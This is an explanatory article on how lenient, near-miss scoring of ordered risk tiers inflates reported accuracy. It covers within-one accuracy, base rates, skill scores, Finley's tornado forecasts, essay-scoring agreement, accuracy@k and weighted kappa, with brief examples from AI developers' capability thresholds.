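# Lenient scoring of ordered risk tiers and how it overstates accuracy

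## Ordered risk tiers and how their accuracy is reported

People in many fields sort risks into ordered tiers, such as Low, Medium, High and Critical. Emergency departments rank patients by urgency, pathologists grade tumours, weather services issue warnings at several levels of severity, and AI developers compare their models with descriptions of increasingly dangerous abilities. People who rely on the tiers want to know how often the assessor gets them right, and the reported accuracy depends a good deal on what the scorer counts as right.

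Suppose an assessor sorts 100 cases into those four tiers, placing 60 in the correct tier and 39 one tier away from it. The assessor can report an accuracy of 60%, or 99% if near misses count as hits, and both figures are calculated correctly from the same assignments.

The lower figure is exact accuracy, the share of cases placed in the correct tier. The higher one is within-one accuracy, the share placed in the correct tier or a tier next to it. A scoring method's tolerance band is the range of error it counts as correct, which for within-one accuracy is one tier on either side. Lenient scoring is any method that gives full or partial credit for a wrong tier. Some scorers give half credit for a near miss. Others merge tiers, which has a similar effect because it leaves few boundaries to get wrong.

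### Order without distance

Risk tiers have an order but no known spacing. Critical is worse than High, and High is worse than Medium, but the names don't show how much worse, or whether the two gaps are the same size. Statisticians call such a scale ordinal. *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (Stevens, 1946) describes it as one of four types. On a nominal scale, numbers are only names, like those on football shirts. An ordinal scale adds rank, as in the hardness of minerals. An interval scale adds equal steps, as in degrees Celsius, and a ratio scale also has a true zero, as in length.

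An ordinal scale carries only rank, so anyone may renumber its tiers as long as the order stays the same. Stevens judged a statistic by whether it still holds after the renumbering. For example, one group has three cases rated Low, Low and Critical, and another has three rated Medium. If the tiers are numbered 1, 2, 3 and 4, both groups average 2. If Critical is numbered 10 instead, the order is unchanged, but the first group averages 4 and the second still averages 2. The median case is Low in the first group and Medium in the second under either numbering.

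Vanbelle, Engelhart and Blix (2024), in *A comprehensive guide to study the agreement and reliability of multi-observer ordinal data*, also note that the numbers on clinical scales are labels, that any distance between categories is arbitrary, and that researchers commonly just assume neighbouring categories are equally far apart. Stevens did not want to ban averages on ordinal scales, since they often give useful results in practice, but he warned that they are wrong to the extent that the steps are unequal.

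The same caution applies to near misses. Counting every one-tier error the same assumes that mistaking Medium for Low matters as much as mistaking Critical for High, but the scale itself doesn't justify that assumption.

### Thresholds

Most risk tiers are ranges of an underlying quantity that varies smoothly. A threshold is the boundary between two adjacent tiers, so a scale with K tiers has K − 1 thresholds. If x is the underlying quantity and t₁, t₂ and so on are the thresholds in rising order, a case belongs to the lowest tier when x is below t₁, to the next when x is at least t₁ but below t₂, and to the top tier when x is at or above the last threshold.

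Storm warnings are an example of ordered risk tiers. The US National Hurricane Center issues a tropical storm warning when it expects sustained winds of 39 to 73 miles per hour, and a hurricane warning when it expects 74 or more. With "no warning" as the lowest tier, there are three tiers separated by two thresholds.

Grouping wind speeds into tiers discards information that no method of scoring the tiers can recover. A forecast of 73 miles per hour for a storm that reaches 75 is one tier off, while a forecast of 40 for a storm that reaches 73 counts as correct. Some tier errors are as small as the first, which is probably the best reason for giving credit to near misses. But within-one accuracy also gives full credit to a forecast of 45 for a storm that reaches 140, because that is one tier off too.

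In medicine, the quantity that the tiers divide is often harder to define. During labour, midwives and obstetricians read a cardiotocogram, a trace of the baby's heart rate and the mother's contractions, and classify it as normal, suspicious or pathological. They weigh several features of the trace, so the boundaries between tiers are partly a matter of judgement. Staff use the tier to help decide whether to intervene in the birth.

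AI developers define their capability thresholds in words. Each threshold describes a level of AI ability at which the developer's policy calls for stronger safeguards. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company does not deploy a model that reaches a High threshold until it has sufficiently minimized the associated risks, and a model that reaches a Critical threshold needs safeguards even during development. Anthropic's AI Safety Levels are graded sets of safeguards. They are easy to confuse with capability thresholds, and Anthropic itself once used the term for models as well as safeguards. It narrowed the meaning in 2024, according to the changelog of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

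In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, for example, Anthropic judged that the model had reached the CB-1 threshold, meaning that it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic also judged, with some uncertainty, that the model fell short of CB-2, which requires a model to stand in for the rare experts otherwise needed to develop a novel weapon.

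No fixed measurement separates CB-1 from CB-2 in the way that a wind speed of 74 miles per hour separates a tropical storm from a hurricane. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) wrote that test scores rose moderately for the next release and Anthropic decided whether that crossed a new threshold, but that it remained unclear how high a score would have been enough. Mowshowitz still agreed with the company's decision on CB-2. Anthropic acknowledged part of this difficulty in 2025, writing that capability thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels".

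### Agreement, accuracy and forecasts

A table that compares two lists of risk tiers can measure quite different things, depending on where the lists come from. Accuracy reports often don't clearly distinguish these measurements, because the arithmetic looks the same.

If both lists come from raters, the table measures agreement. Vanbelle and colleagues work through an earlier study in which experts classified 33 cardiotocograms. Two of the experts chose the same tier for 23 traces, an exact agreement of 69.7%. They were one tier apart on the other ten and never split between normal and pathological, so their within-one agreement was 100%.

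In all ten disagreements, Expert 2 chose the more serious tier. Expert 2 called 12 traces pathological, while Expert 1 called 6. The table doesn't show which expert was closer to the truth. Expert 2 may have overestimated the risk, or Expert 1 may have underestimated it. Even if two experts with the same training agreed on every trace, both could be wrong.

The same 33 traces also show how much the assumed distance between tiers can matter. The two experts differed by 0.30 tiers on average, counting both steps on the scale as equal. Four of their disagreements were between normal and suspicious, and six were between suspicious and pathological. If the upper step counted three times as much as the lower one, the same ratings would give an average of 0.67.

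Measuring a rating's accuracy requires a reference standard, a separate source that establishes the true tier. For a storm, it can be the wind speed recorded by instruments. For a trace of a baby's heart, it might be a test of umbilical cord blood after birth, which can reveal whether the baby ran short of oxygen. Reference standards have errors too, and sometimes hardly any standard is available. For example, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) describes the decision that a model has reached a threshold as a "holistic judgment" informed by test results and other evidence, and no instrument reading confirms that judgment afterwards.

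OpenAI also reports that it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence that they had. Scoring such a precautionary tier as a best guess about the model's ability would count deliberate caution as error.

Forecasting means naming a tier before anyone can know it. A hurricane forecaster must name one while the storm is still at sea, so the forecast can miss because the storm turned, even if the forecaster read every instrument correctly. A forecast also needs a clear statement of what will count as the outcome. Someone who predicts that an AI model will reach a High threshold next year may be predicting the model's ability or the developer's announcement. A forecaster could be right about the ability and still be scored as wrong because the developer judged it differently.

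### Base rates, baselines and the skill score

Even with a good reference standard, a percentage correct means little unless we know how hard the cases were. That depends largely on the base rate, which is how often each tier occurs in the cases being scored. If 95 of 100 days in a town's storm season call for no warning, a forecaster who says "no warning" every morning without looking at a weather map has an exact accuracy of 95%.

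That forecaster is making a constant guess, the same tier for every case. Nobody would pay for the service, but it makes a useful baseline, a simple method whose score a real forecaster ought to beat. The skill score expresses the improvement over the baseline as a share of the improvement that was possible:

skill = (score − baseline score) / (perfect score − baseline score)

A skill of 1 is perfect and a skill of 0 is no better than the baseline. If a real forecaster in the same town is right on 97 days, the skill is (97 − 95) / (100 − 95), or 0.4. In a stormier town, where only 60 days in 100 call for no warning, a second forecaster who is right on 84 days has a skill of (84 − 60) / (100 − 60), or 0.6, which is higher than the first forecaster's despite the lower accuracy. A forecaster who does worse than the constant guess gets a negative score. In the calmer town, 90 correct days would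 give −1.

Some scores measure error, so lower is better and a perfect forecaster scores zero. The formula then reduces to 1 − error / baseline error, with the same meaning as before.

How skilful a forecaster looks depends on the baseline. The simplest baseline is a constant guess, the same tier every time. Where conditions persist from day to day, guessing yesterday's tier may be much harder to beat, and a forecaster who looks skilful against the constant guess can look ordinary against it. The scorer has to mark the baseline by the same rules as the forecaster, so if the forecaster gets credit for near misses, the baseline must too.

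Base rates also affect studies of agreement. Vanbelle and colleagues separate agreement, which is how close the ratings are, from reliability, which is how well a measurement distinguishes between patients despite its errors. Reliability depends on how much the patients vary. For example, two midwives who saw only healthy labours could agree on nearly every trace without showing that either would recognise a dangerous one.

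### A worked table

The table below shows an invented example of 100 cases, each with a true tier given by a reference standard. The rows show the true tier, and the columns show the tier the assessor assigned.

| True tier | Assigned Low | Assigned Medium | Assigned High | Assigned Critical | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Low | 38 | 12 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Medium | 10 | 16 | 4 | 0 | 30 |
| High | 0 | 9 | 5 | 1 | 15 |
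| Critical | 0 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| Total | 48 | 38 | 12 | 2 | 100 |

The right-hand column gives the base rates. Half the cases are Low, 30% are Medium, 15% are High and 5% are Critical. Many real risk scales also have most cases in the lower tiers and few in the upper ones. The bottom row shows how often the assessor used each tier.

Each row shows how the assessor rated the cases that truly belong to one tier. Of the 15 cases that were truly High, the assessor put 9 in Medium, 5 in High and 1 in Critical. Correct assignments lie on the diagonal from top left to bottom right. The assessor rated cases to the right of the diagonal too high and cases to the left too low.

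Exact accuracy is the sum of the diagonal divided by the number of cases:

(38 + 16 + 5 + 1) / 100 = 60%

Within-one accuracy also takes in every cell that touches the diagonal from the left or right. Row by row, those cells hold 12 Low cases, 10 + 4 Medium cases, 9 + 1 High cases and 3 Critical cases, which makes 39:

(60 + 39) / 100 = 99%

Let n(i, j) be the number of cases with true tier i and assigned tier j, and let N be the total number of cases. Exact accuracy is the sum of n(i, j) over all pairs where i = j, divided by N. Within-one accuracy is the sum over all pairs where i and j differ by at most 1, also divided by N. A wider tolerance band would raise this limit to 2 or 3. On a four-tier scale, every assignment would count as correct with a limit of 3.

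Only one case in the table is off by more than one tier, a Critical case that the assessor rated Medium. With only four tiers and so many cases near the bottom, errors of two or more tiers were unlikely, and an assessor who ignored the cases could have scored close to the same 99%.

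## What near-miss credit gives to a guesser

Someone who never looks at a single case can score well if near misses count as correct. Suppose a scale has K tiers, all equally common, and a guesser rolls a fair K-sided die for each case. There are K × K combinations of true tier and guessed tier, all equally likely. In K of them the guess is exactly right. In another 2(K − 1) it is one tier off, because each of the K − 1 thresholds separates two neighbouring tiers, and either can be the truth while the other is the guess. On average, the guesser's within-one accuracy is

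(K + 2(K − 1)) / K² = (3K − 2) / K²

When three tiers are equally common and adjacent tiers count as correct, a guesser who picks tiers at random scores 7/9 on average, or 78%. The guesser loses credit only by guessing the top tier for a bottom-tier case or the reverse. With K tiers, the score approaches 3/K as K grows, which is three times what the same guesser earns under exact scoring.

A guesser can score higher by always naming the same middle tier than by picking tiers at random. Because a middle tier has two neighbours rather than one, the guess gets credit for three tiers instead of the two an end tier would cover. If all K tiers are equally common, this strategy scores 3/K.

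| Number of tiers | Exact accuracy, any guess | Within-one accuracy, random guess | Within-one accuracy, constant middle guess |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 3 | 33% | 78% | 100% |
| 4 | 25% | 63% | 75% |
| 5 | 20% | 52% | 60% |
| 6 | 17% | 44% | 50% |
| 10 | 10% | 28% | 30% |

The 100% in the top row holds whatever the base rates are, because both of the other tiers are one step from the middle tier. The two experts who read the 33 cardiotocograms had a within-one agreement of 100%. A midwife who marked every trace "suspicious", the middle tier, without reading any of them would also have had 100% agreement with either expert.

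On longer scales, the score from always guessing the same tier depends on the base rates. This score is the share of cases in that tier plus the shares in the tiers on either side, so it is highest when cases cluster in neighbouring tiers, as they do on most risk scales. It is lowest when cases split between the two extremes. Even then, on a six-tier scale, guessing the second tier gets credit for every case in the bottom three tiers and guessing the fifth gets credit for every case in the top three, so one of them must score at least 50%.

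### Guessing on the worked table

These are the scores of several ways of guessing on the 100 cases in the worked table, with the assessor's own scores for comparison.

| Method | Exact accuracy | Within-one accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|
| Always Low | 50% | 80% |
| Always Medium | 30% | 95% |
| Always High | 15% | 50% |
| Always Critical | 5% | 20% |
| Assessor's labels, shuffled at random | 37% | 81% |
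| Assessor | 60% | 99% |

Always answering Medium scores 95% when answers within one tier count as correct, although only 30 of the 100 cases are Medium. Under exact scoring, the best constant guess is Low, the most common tier. Near-miss credit moves the best constant guess towards the middle of the scale, where it also gets credit for cases one tier above or below.

The assessor's skill over the Medium guess is (99 − 95) / (100 − 95), or 0.80. This figure rests on the five Critical cases, the only ones the Medium guess gets wrong. The assessor rated four of them High or Critical. If the assessor had rated one more of them Medium, the skill would have dropped to 0.60. An assessor who handled those five cases the same way and rated the other 95 Medium would also have a skill of 0.80, with an exact accuracy of 31%. Under exact scoring, the real assessor's skill over the best constant guess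 is (60 − 50) / (100 − 50), or 0.20.

Another common remedy is to correct for chance. The scorer keeps the assessor's labels (48 Low, 38 Medium, 12 High and 2 Critical) but imagines dealing them out to the cases at random. A Low case would then get a label of Low or Medium 86% of the time, a Medium case would get one of its three acceptable labels 98% of the time, and so on. Weighting each tier by its base rate gives

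0.50 × 0.86 + 0.30 × 0.98 + 0.15 × 0.52 + 0.05 × 0.14 = 0.809

The corrected score is (0.99 − 0.809) / (1 − 0.809), or about 0.95. Correcting exact accuracy the same way gives 0.36, so correcting for chance leaves most of the leniency in place. The correction uses the 81% scored by shuffled labels as its baseline, which is much easier to beat than the 95% scored by someone who always says Medium. It also still counts the same near misses as correct.

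### Finley's tornadoes

Meteorologists learned an early lesson about baselines from a dispute that began in 1884. That spring, John Finley of the US Army Signal Corps issued experimental forecasts of whether conditions favoured tornadoes in 18 districts of the central and eastern United States. *The Finley Affair* (Murphy, 1996) pools the results. Finley forecast a tornado 100 times and was right 28 times. Another 23 tornadoes came without a forecast, and on 2,680 occasions he forecast no tornado and none came. He was correct in 2,708 of 2,803 forecasts, or 96.6%.

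Two months after Finley published, G. K. Gilbert pointed out that anyone could have scored 98.2% by never forecasting a tornado, since 2,752 of the 2,803 occasions had none. Finley's skill relative to that constant guess was (2,708 − 2,752) / (2,803 − 2,752), or −0.86.

Yet Finley plainly knew something about tornadoes. More than a quarter of his tornado forecasts came true, although tornadoes occurred on fewer than 2% of occasions. Gilbert proposed a score that leaves out the easy correct forecasts of no tornado and the hits expected by chance, and Finley's forecasts scored 0.216. The philosopher C. S. Peirce took the share of tornadoes that Finley forecast (28 of 51), subtracted the share of tornado-free occasions with a false alarm (72 of 2,752), and got 0.523. *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts*, a teaching page from the Australian weather research centre CAWCR, reports a 36% improvement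 on random chance.

That last figure and the −0.86 describe the same forecasts. Finley was right more often than if he had scattered 100 tornado forecasts at random over the 2,803 occasions (94.7%), but less often than if he had never forecast a tornado (98.2%). The worked table has the same gap between shuffled labels and the best constant guess. Finley's scale had only two tiers, so near-miss credit played no part in his score. Very uneven base rates alone made a high percentage meaningless, and near-miss credit makes that problem worse.

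### Adjacent agreement in essay scoring

Essay graders have counted near misses for decades and call the measure adjacent agreement. Two readers score the same essay, and the testing organization reports how often their scores match or differ by one point. Powers (2000), in *Computer Reader Agreement for the GRE Writing Assessment*, called this traditional for many writing tests. Using essays from about 1,500 people who took the GRE, an American graduate admissions test, Powers showed how much of the agreement could arise by chance and recommended that testers routinely compute chance-corrected statistics as well.

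Stemler (2004), in *A Comparison of Consensus, Consistency, and Measurement Approaches to Estimating Interrater Reliability*, notes two practical reasons for counting adjacent scores as agreement: training readers to agree exactly takes a lot of time and labour, and the exact score sometimes doesn't matter much. But Stemler warns that short scales inflate adjacent agreement. On a scale from 1 to 4, a rate below 90% would be surprising.

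Random guessing can't explain a figure that high, since with four equally common scores a guess is within one point only 63% of the time. But essay scores tend to bunch in the middle. If 5% of essays deserve a 1 and 5% deserve a 4, a reader who gives every essay a 2 is within one point of the right score 95% of the time.

Some organizations define "agreement" to include near misses. In the statistics for the Massachusetts teacher licensing tests (MTEL), two scorers are "in agreement" if their scores are identical or adjacent. Pearson's *Test Statistics Report for Performance Assignments (Annotated Report Sample)* illustrates the format with a sample agreement rate of 98.7%, made up of 67.4% exact and 31.3% adjacent agreement. The layout is good because readers can see the rate of exact agreement in the next column.

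Adjacent agreement can still reveal a bad scorer if the scale is long enough and the cases are hard enough. In 2001, researchers invited writing specialists, linguists and software experts to write essays that would fool e-rater, a computer program that scores GRE essays. A summary by the National Council of Teachers of English reports that human readers came within one point of each other 92% of the time, while e-rater came within one point of the readers only 65% of the time. On the GRE's six-point scale, always giving the same middle score would achieve 50% adjacent agreement if all scores were equally common.

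Texas uses adjacency to decide when a school essay needs another opinion. The Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration* describes how people and a scoring engine mark the essays. When two people mark an essay, an expert is brought in only if their scores are more than one point apart. Otherwise the two scores are added together, so a one-point disagreement still affects the pupil's result. But one of the two rubrics runs from 0 to 2, and a reader who gave every essay a 1 on it would never be more than one point away from the other reader.

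The agency judges the engine more strictly. It flags an engine whose exact agreement with the final human score falls more than 5.25 percentage points below the exact agreement between two human readers. It also checks the average scores and weighted kappa, which penalizes distant disagreements more than near ones.

Wood, Yao and colleagues (2021) found similar rules when they reviewed 16 sources for the testing company ACT in *Establishing Standards of Best Practice in Automated Scoring*. One of those sources, a report by the test publisher CTB, found that an engine could do well on weighted kappa while its exact agreement was low, usually because it gave scores adjacent to the human ones. Exact agreement therefore needs watching too. The CTB report also repeats a warning that two raters can agree closely because both avoid the ends of the scale. A rater who avoids the ends is partway to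 always guessing the middle, perhaps without meaning to be.

### Accuracy within k levels

Machine-learning researchers use the same measure and usually call it accuracy within k, or accuracy@k. It counts a prediction as correct if it is within k levels of the true one, so k = 0 is exact accuracy and k = 1 is within-one accuracy.

Śliwa's (2025) master's thesis on predicting monster difficulty in a tabletop game, *Application of predictive machine learning in pen&paper RPG game design*, recommends accuracy@1, which also counts predictions one level off as correct. Śliwa calls exact accuracy very harsh because it treats a miss by one level like a miss by ten, and considers accuracy@1 often "more informative and practical". *Application of machine learning to monster level prediction* (2026), on the same task, also calls exact accuracy harsh and reports both metrics.

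The game has 23 levels, so random guessing would score about 13% within one level if the levels were equally common. Śliwa's machine-learning models scored between 93% and 98%, so they had clearly learned a great deal. A simpler method modelled on how people estimate the levels scored 86%. But the measure hardly separated the better models from each other. Two models with exact accuracies of 65% and 81% both scored 97% within one, which hides a 16-point difference that would matter to a designer choosing between them. Śliwa suggests looking at the gap between the two accuracies, which is the share of predictions that were close but wrong. This avoids the problem as long as both figures are printed.

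A guess is more likely to earn near-miss credit on a shorter scale. *MetaPersona* (2026) reports within-one accuracy for predicted answers to survey questions with five options, from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree". Predicting the middle option for everybody would fail only for people who chose one of the two extremes. The paper also reports the average size of the error and weighted kappa, which make this strategy easier to spot. *Ordinality in Discrete-level Question Difficulty Estimation* (2025) points out that exam questions of medium difficulty dominate many datasets, and calls for a measure that accounts for both the order of the levels and their uneven base rates.

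Chang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Measurement Risk in Supervised Financial NLP*, checked whether within-one accuracy could still tell models apart on a real benchmark. The task is to grade Japanese companies' replies to investors on five levels, from strong refusal (−2) to strong commitment (+2). Of the 253 replies, 139 are weak commitments (+1), and most of the rest are one level above or below.

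Chang and colleagues decided in advance to rank models only by measures on which at least 15% of the scale lies above the constant guess's score. Within-one accuracy did not qualify, because they reported that always answering +1 scores 91%. Their own counts of the replies give a higher score of 240 out of 253, or 95%. Under the main settings, the best and worst of the four language models differed by only 4 percentage points on this measure.

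Exact accuracy passed the test, because always answering +1 scores only 55% by that measure. Under the same settings, the best model scored 62% and the other three scored between 54% and 56%, about the same as the constant guess.

### When the reference is wrong

The best argument for near-miss credit is that the reference standard contains errors too. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) makes a version of this argument for reward models, which are trained to predict which of two AI answers people prefer and, in this case, how strongly. It reports accuracy within one and two levels because neighbouring strengths of preference may overlap in human judgment. If one person calls an answer "better" and another "slightly better", there may be no fact that makes either wrong.

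Exact scoring penalizes this kind of noise. Suppose two readers each give an essay the right score 80% of the time and otherwise miss by one point, too high or too low equally often. If their errors are independent, they agree exactly on 66% of essays, differ by one point on 32% and differ by two on 2%. A program that scored every essay perfectly would match either reader only 80% of the time, and it would be unfair to count the other 20% as the program's errors.

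That is why it makes sense to compare a scoring engine with the agreement between two people, as Texas does, instead of with 100%. For the same reason, no one should expect a perfect score when the reference is the cardiotocogram experts, who chose the same tier for about 70% of traces.

But the argument justifies only as much credit as there is noise in the reference standard. Suppose the reference is wrong in 10 of the 100 cases in the worked table. At most 10 of the assessor's 40 apparent errors could then be correct, which would raise exact accuracy from 60% to 70%. If the assessor shared some of the reference's mistakes, the true figure would be lower, possibly as low as 50%. In general, a reference that is wrong in x% of cases can shift exact accuracy by at most x percentage points in either direction. Defending the 99% on these grounds would mean believing that the reference was wrong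 in at least 39 cases, including every one the assessor missed by a single tier, and few people would use a reference with that many errors.

Errors in the reference data can also fall mostly in one direction. Finley complained that there were too few reporting stations to cover the districts and that the tornado reports were incomplete. Some of the 72 false alarms may therefore have been real tornadoes that nobody reported. Observers are much less likely to have reported many tornadoes that never happened. A scorer allowing for this would have reason to forgive some false alarms, but not missed tornadoes.

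### The double penalty

Weather forecasters have a related complaint about exact scoring. A detailed forecast might predict a thunderstorm of the right strength but place it 20 kilometres from where it breaks out. If the scorer checks the map square by square, that forecast is wrong twice, once where the storm was and once where it was predicted. A forecast with no storm is wrong only once. Meteorologists call this the double penalty, and it favours vague forecasts over detailed ones that most people would find more useful.

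One common response is to compare the forecast with the weather over a neighbourhood instead of a single grid square, then repeat the comparison with larger and larger neighbourhoods. This shows how far off the forecast tends to be, which is more useful than a single pass mark.

The double-penalty complaint applies only partly to risk tiers. Exact accuracy counts a High case rated Medium as one error, but scoring each tier separately counts it as two, a missed High and a false Medium. A storm forecast in the wrong place can still have the right strength, whereas a risk in the wrong tier has the wrong severity by definition. Whether that matters depends on what people do differently in the two tiers.

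### Setting a fair tolerance band

A tolerance band is fair if the scorer sets its width beforehand, based on measured error in the reference labels. One way to measure that error is to have a second group of experts label a sample of the cases without seeing the first group's answers. If the two groups nearly always choose the same tier, there is little error to allow for. If they often differ by one tier, the scorer can accept either answer for the cases on which they split and require the agreed tier for the rest. If the scorer instead chooses the width after seeing the results, they can nearly always find one that makes the assessor look good.

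The scorer also has to report the baseline, scored with the same tolerance. In the worked table, reporting "99% accurate" alone would be misleading, because always answering Medium scores 95%. By the rule Chang and colleagues used, within-one accuracy would fail on this table too, because the constant guess leaves only 5 percentage points for improvement.

On a three-tier scale, reference error can't justify a one-tier band, however large the error is, because always guessing the middle tier scores 100%. If the tiers are based on a measured quantity, the scorer can set the band in that quantity's units instead. For storm warnings, the scorer could accept any wind forecast within 5 miles per hour of the recorded speed. A forecast of 73 for a storm that reached 75 would then count as correct, but a forecast of 45 for one that reached 140 would not.

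## Partial credit in agreement statistics, from clinical raters to AI judges

Within-one accuracy gives a near miss the same credit as a correct answer. Researchers comparing two raters on an ordered scale often use weighted kappa instead, which gives a near miss only partial credit and then corrects for chance, so a rater who always picks the middle tier can't score well. But the researcher chooses how much credit a near miss gets, and the most common choice is generous.

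### Cohen's kappa

The psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced kappa in 1960. It compares how often two raters disagree with how often they would disagree by chance.

In the worked table, the assessor's label differs from the true tier in 40 of the 100 cases, so the observed disagreement is 0.40. The disagreement expected by chance depends on how often each tier appears in the two lists. Low makes up 50% of the true tiers and 48% of the assessor's labels. If the assessor had dealt out the same labels at random, the lists would match on Low in 0.50 × 0.48, or 24%, of cases. The matches on all four tiers add up to

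0.240 + 0.114 + 0.018 + 0.001 = 0.373

That leaves an expected disagreement of 0.627, so

kappa = 1 − observed disagreement / expected disagreement = 1 − 0.40 / 0.627 = 0.36

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance. Guessing the same label for every item always scores 0, because shuffling identical labels changes nothing.

Cohen designed kappa for scales without an order, so every disagreement counts the same. Suppose a rival assessor gets the same 60 cases right and uses each tier as often as the original assessor does, but rates three Critical cases Low instead of High, and three Medium cases High instead of Low. The rival's kappa is also 0.36. The main argument for weights is that most people who rely on the tiers would much prefer the original assessor.

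### Adding weights

Cohen published a weighted version in 1968. Each disagreement now carries a penalty that grows with the distance between the two ratings. Under linear weights the penalty is the number of tiers, and under quadratic weights it is the square of that number. The rest of the calculation stays the same. These are the figures for the worked table:

| Distance between ratings | Observed share of cases | Share expected by chance | Linear penalty | Quadratic penalty |
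|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 tier | 0.39 | 0.436 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 tiers | 0.01 | 0.157 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 tiers | 0.00 | 0.034 | 3 | 9 |

Multiplying each share by its penalty and adding up gives

linear kappa = 1 − 0.41 / 0.852 = 0.52

quadratic kappa = 1 − 0.43 / 1.370 = 0.69

The rival assessor scores 0.45 and 0.51, so both weighted versions separate the two.

The assessor's average penalty hardly changes between the three versions (0.40, 0.41 and 0.43). Kappa rises because the average penalty expected by chance more than doubles. Randomly assigned labels would often be two or three tiers off, while the assessor's almost never were. That is a real achievement, but random labels are easy to beat. Always answering Medium would give an average squared penalty of 0.85, and relative to that baseline the assessor's skill is 1 − 0.43 / 0.85, or 0.49.

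Many papers also describe kappa values with verbal labels. In 1977 the statisticians Landis and Koch called values from 0.21 to 0.40 "fair", 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate", 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial" and anything higher "almost perfect", while acknowledging that the divisions were arbitrary. By these labels, agreement on the same 100 ratings is fair without weights, moderate with linear weights and substantial with quadratic weights.

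### Choosing the power

Linear and quadratic weights belong to a family in which the penalty is the distance raised to some power. On a scale with K tiers, the credit for an error of d tiers is

credit = 1 − (d / (K − 1))^power

van Oest (2022), in *The Dependence of Chance-Corrected Weighted Agreement Coefficients on the Power Parameter*, sets out what this means on a five-tier scale:

| Power | 1 tier off | 2 tiers off | 3 tiers off | 4 tiers off |
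|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Close to 0 (ordinary kappa) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.13 | 0 |
| 1 (linear) | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 2 (quadratic) | 0.94 | 0.75 | 0.44 | 0 |

With quadratic weights, a near miss earns 94% of the credit for a correct answer, before the correction for chance.

Van Oest shows that a higher power can raise or lower kappa, depending on how the observed share of errors compares with the expected share at each distance. If the ratio of observed to expected errors falls with distance, a higher power always raises kappa. The ratio falls this way in the worked table, where one-tier errors occur 89% as often as chance would produce, two-tier errors 6% as often, and three-tier errors never. Raters with some knowledge of their subject usually show this pattern, and quadratic kappa was higher than linear kappa in 19 of 20 published tables that the statistician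 Matthijs Warrens recalculated.

Researchers could choose other powers. Cubing the distances would give the worked table a kappa of 0.82, or "almost perfect" agreement. A power of 0.5 would give 0.44.

van Oest recommends choosing the weights before collecting data. A high power suits situations where only large disagreements cause trouble, and a low power suits those where even small ones are serious. Linear weights are a sensible default when there is no clear reason to prefer either. van Oest also warns that researchers may pick lenient weights to get a high score, and offers a way to estimate what a published kappa would have been under different weights.

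### High kappa with little exact agreement

*Some paradoxical results for the quadratically weighted kappa* (Warrens, 2012) shows that quadratic kappa can stay the same while exact agreement nearly doubles. Three of the paper's examples use a three-tier scale and differ only in how many cases both raters put in the middle tier.

| Cases both raters call the middle tier | Exact agreement | Ordinary kappa | Linear kappa | Quadratic kappa |
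|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 of 29 | 44.8% | 0.165 | 0.344 | 0.500 |
| 21 of 50 | 68.0% | 0.459 | 0.477 | 0.500 |
| 71 of 100 | 84.0% | 0.565 | 0.541 | 0.500 |

Adding a case that both raters call the middle tier shrinks the observed and expected penalties in the same proportion. In the top row they are 0.76 and 1.52, and in the bottom row 0.22 and 0.44, so their ratio stays at one half. Warrens proved that this happens whenever the number of tiers is odd and one rater uses the scale symmetrically, assigning the lowest tier as often as the highest, the second lowest as often as the second highest, and so on.

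Risk scales rarely meet that condition exactly, because the bottom tier usually holds far more cases than the top one. But another of Warrens's examples shows that the verbal label alone can mislead. Two raters using five tiers agreed exactly on only 12 of 30 cases, yet their quadratic kappa was 0.775, which falls in the "substantial" band.

Quadratic kappa behaves much like a correlation. It is high when two raters consider the same cases severe, even if they seldom choose the same tier. In Vanbelle and colleagues' terms, that is closer to reliability than to agreement. Quadratic kappa may be a reasonable choice for someone who only wants to rank patients by urgency, but it is less suitable if each tier triggers a different action.

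Quadratic weights can even give a better score to ratings with fewer correct answers. Suppose an assessor has one Low case and one Medium case left to rate, and one Medium label and one High label left to give them. Rating the Medium case correctly means calling the Low case High, for a penalty of 4. Calling the Low case Medium and the Medium case High gets both wrong, but the total penalty is only 2. Under linear weights, the penalty is 2 either way. Rapallo (2022), in *Analysis of the Weighted Kappa and Its Maximum with Markov Moves*, showed that, for this reason, the table with the highest possible quadratic kappa doesn't always have the most exact agreement. A developer who tuned an AI rater to maximize quadratic kappa could end up with fewer correct ratings.

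Warrens recommends linear weights for anyone who wants to report a single number. Linear kappa is also simple to interpret. It is a weighted average of the ordinary kappas at each threshold, which count two ratings as agreeing if they fall on the same side. In the worked table these kappas are 0.56 between Low and Medium, 0.51 between Medium and High, and 0.26 between High and Critical. The threshold below Critical gets only 8% of the weight because so few cases lie above it. Readers therefore can't see from the overall figure of 0.52 how weak the assessor is at recognizing the most dangerous cases, and it would be better to report all three kappas.

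### Tiers that nobody uses

Kappa can also seem too low when nearly every case belongs in one tier. Two raters may agree almost all the time and still get a low kappa, because chance would have produced nearly as much agreement. The statistician Kilem Gwet proposed two alternatives, AC1 for unordered categories and AC2, which adds weights. Both use a different estimate of chance agreement, which becomes small when one tier dominates.

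AC2 has its own weakness, which a study of infrared images shows clearly. In *Inter- and Intra-Rater Reliability of a Standardized Infrared Thermographic Cellulite Severity Classification*, Szczepańska-Ciszewska, Glinkowski and colleagues (2026) trained five novices to grade cellulite from 0 to IV, mainly by measuring temperature differences across the thigh. Each novice graded 78 scans twice, a week apart, and none of them ever used grades III or IV.

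The study's main analysis used AC2 with quadratic weights on the full five-grade scale. A one-grade error then earns 1 − (1/4)², or 0.9375. If the scale includes only the three grades that the raters used, the same error earns 1 − (1/2)², or 0.75. These were the results for agreement among the five raters:

| Measure | First round | Second round |
|---|---:|---:|
| All five chose the same grade | 26.9% | 33.3% |
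| All five within one grade of each other | 89.7% | 92.3% |
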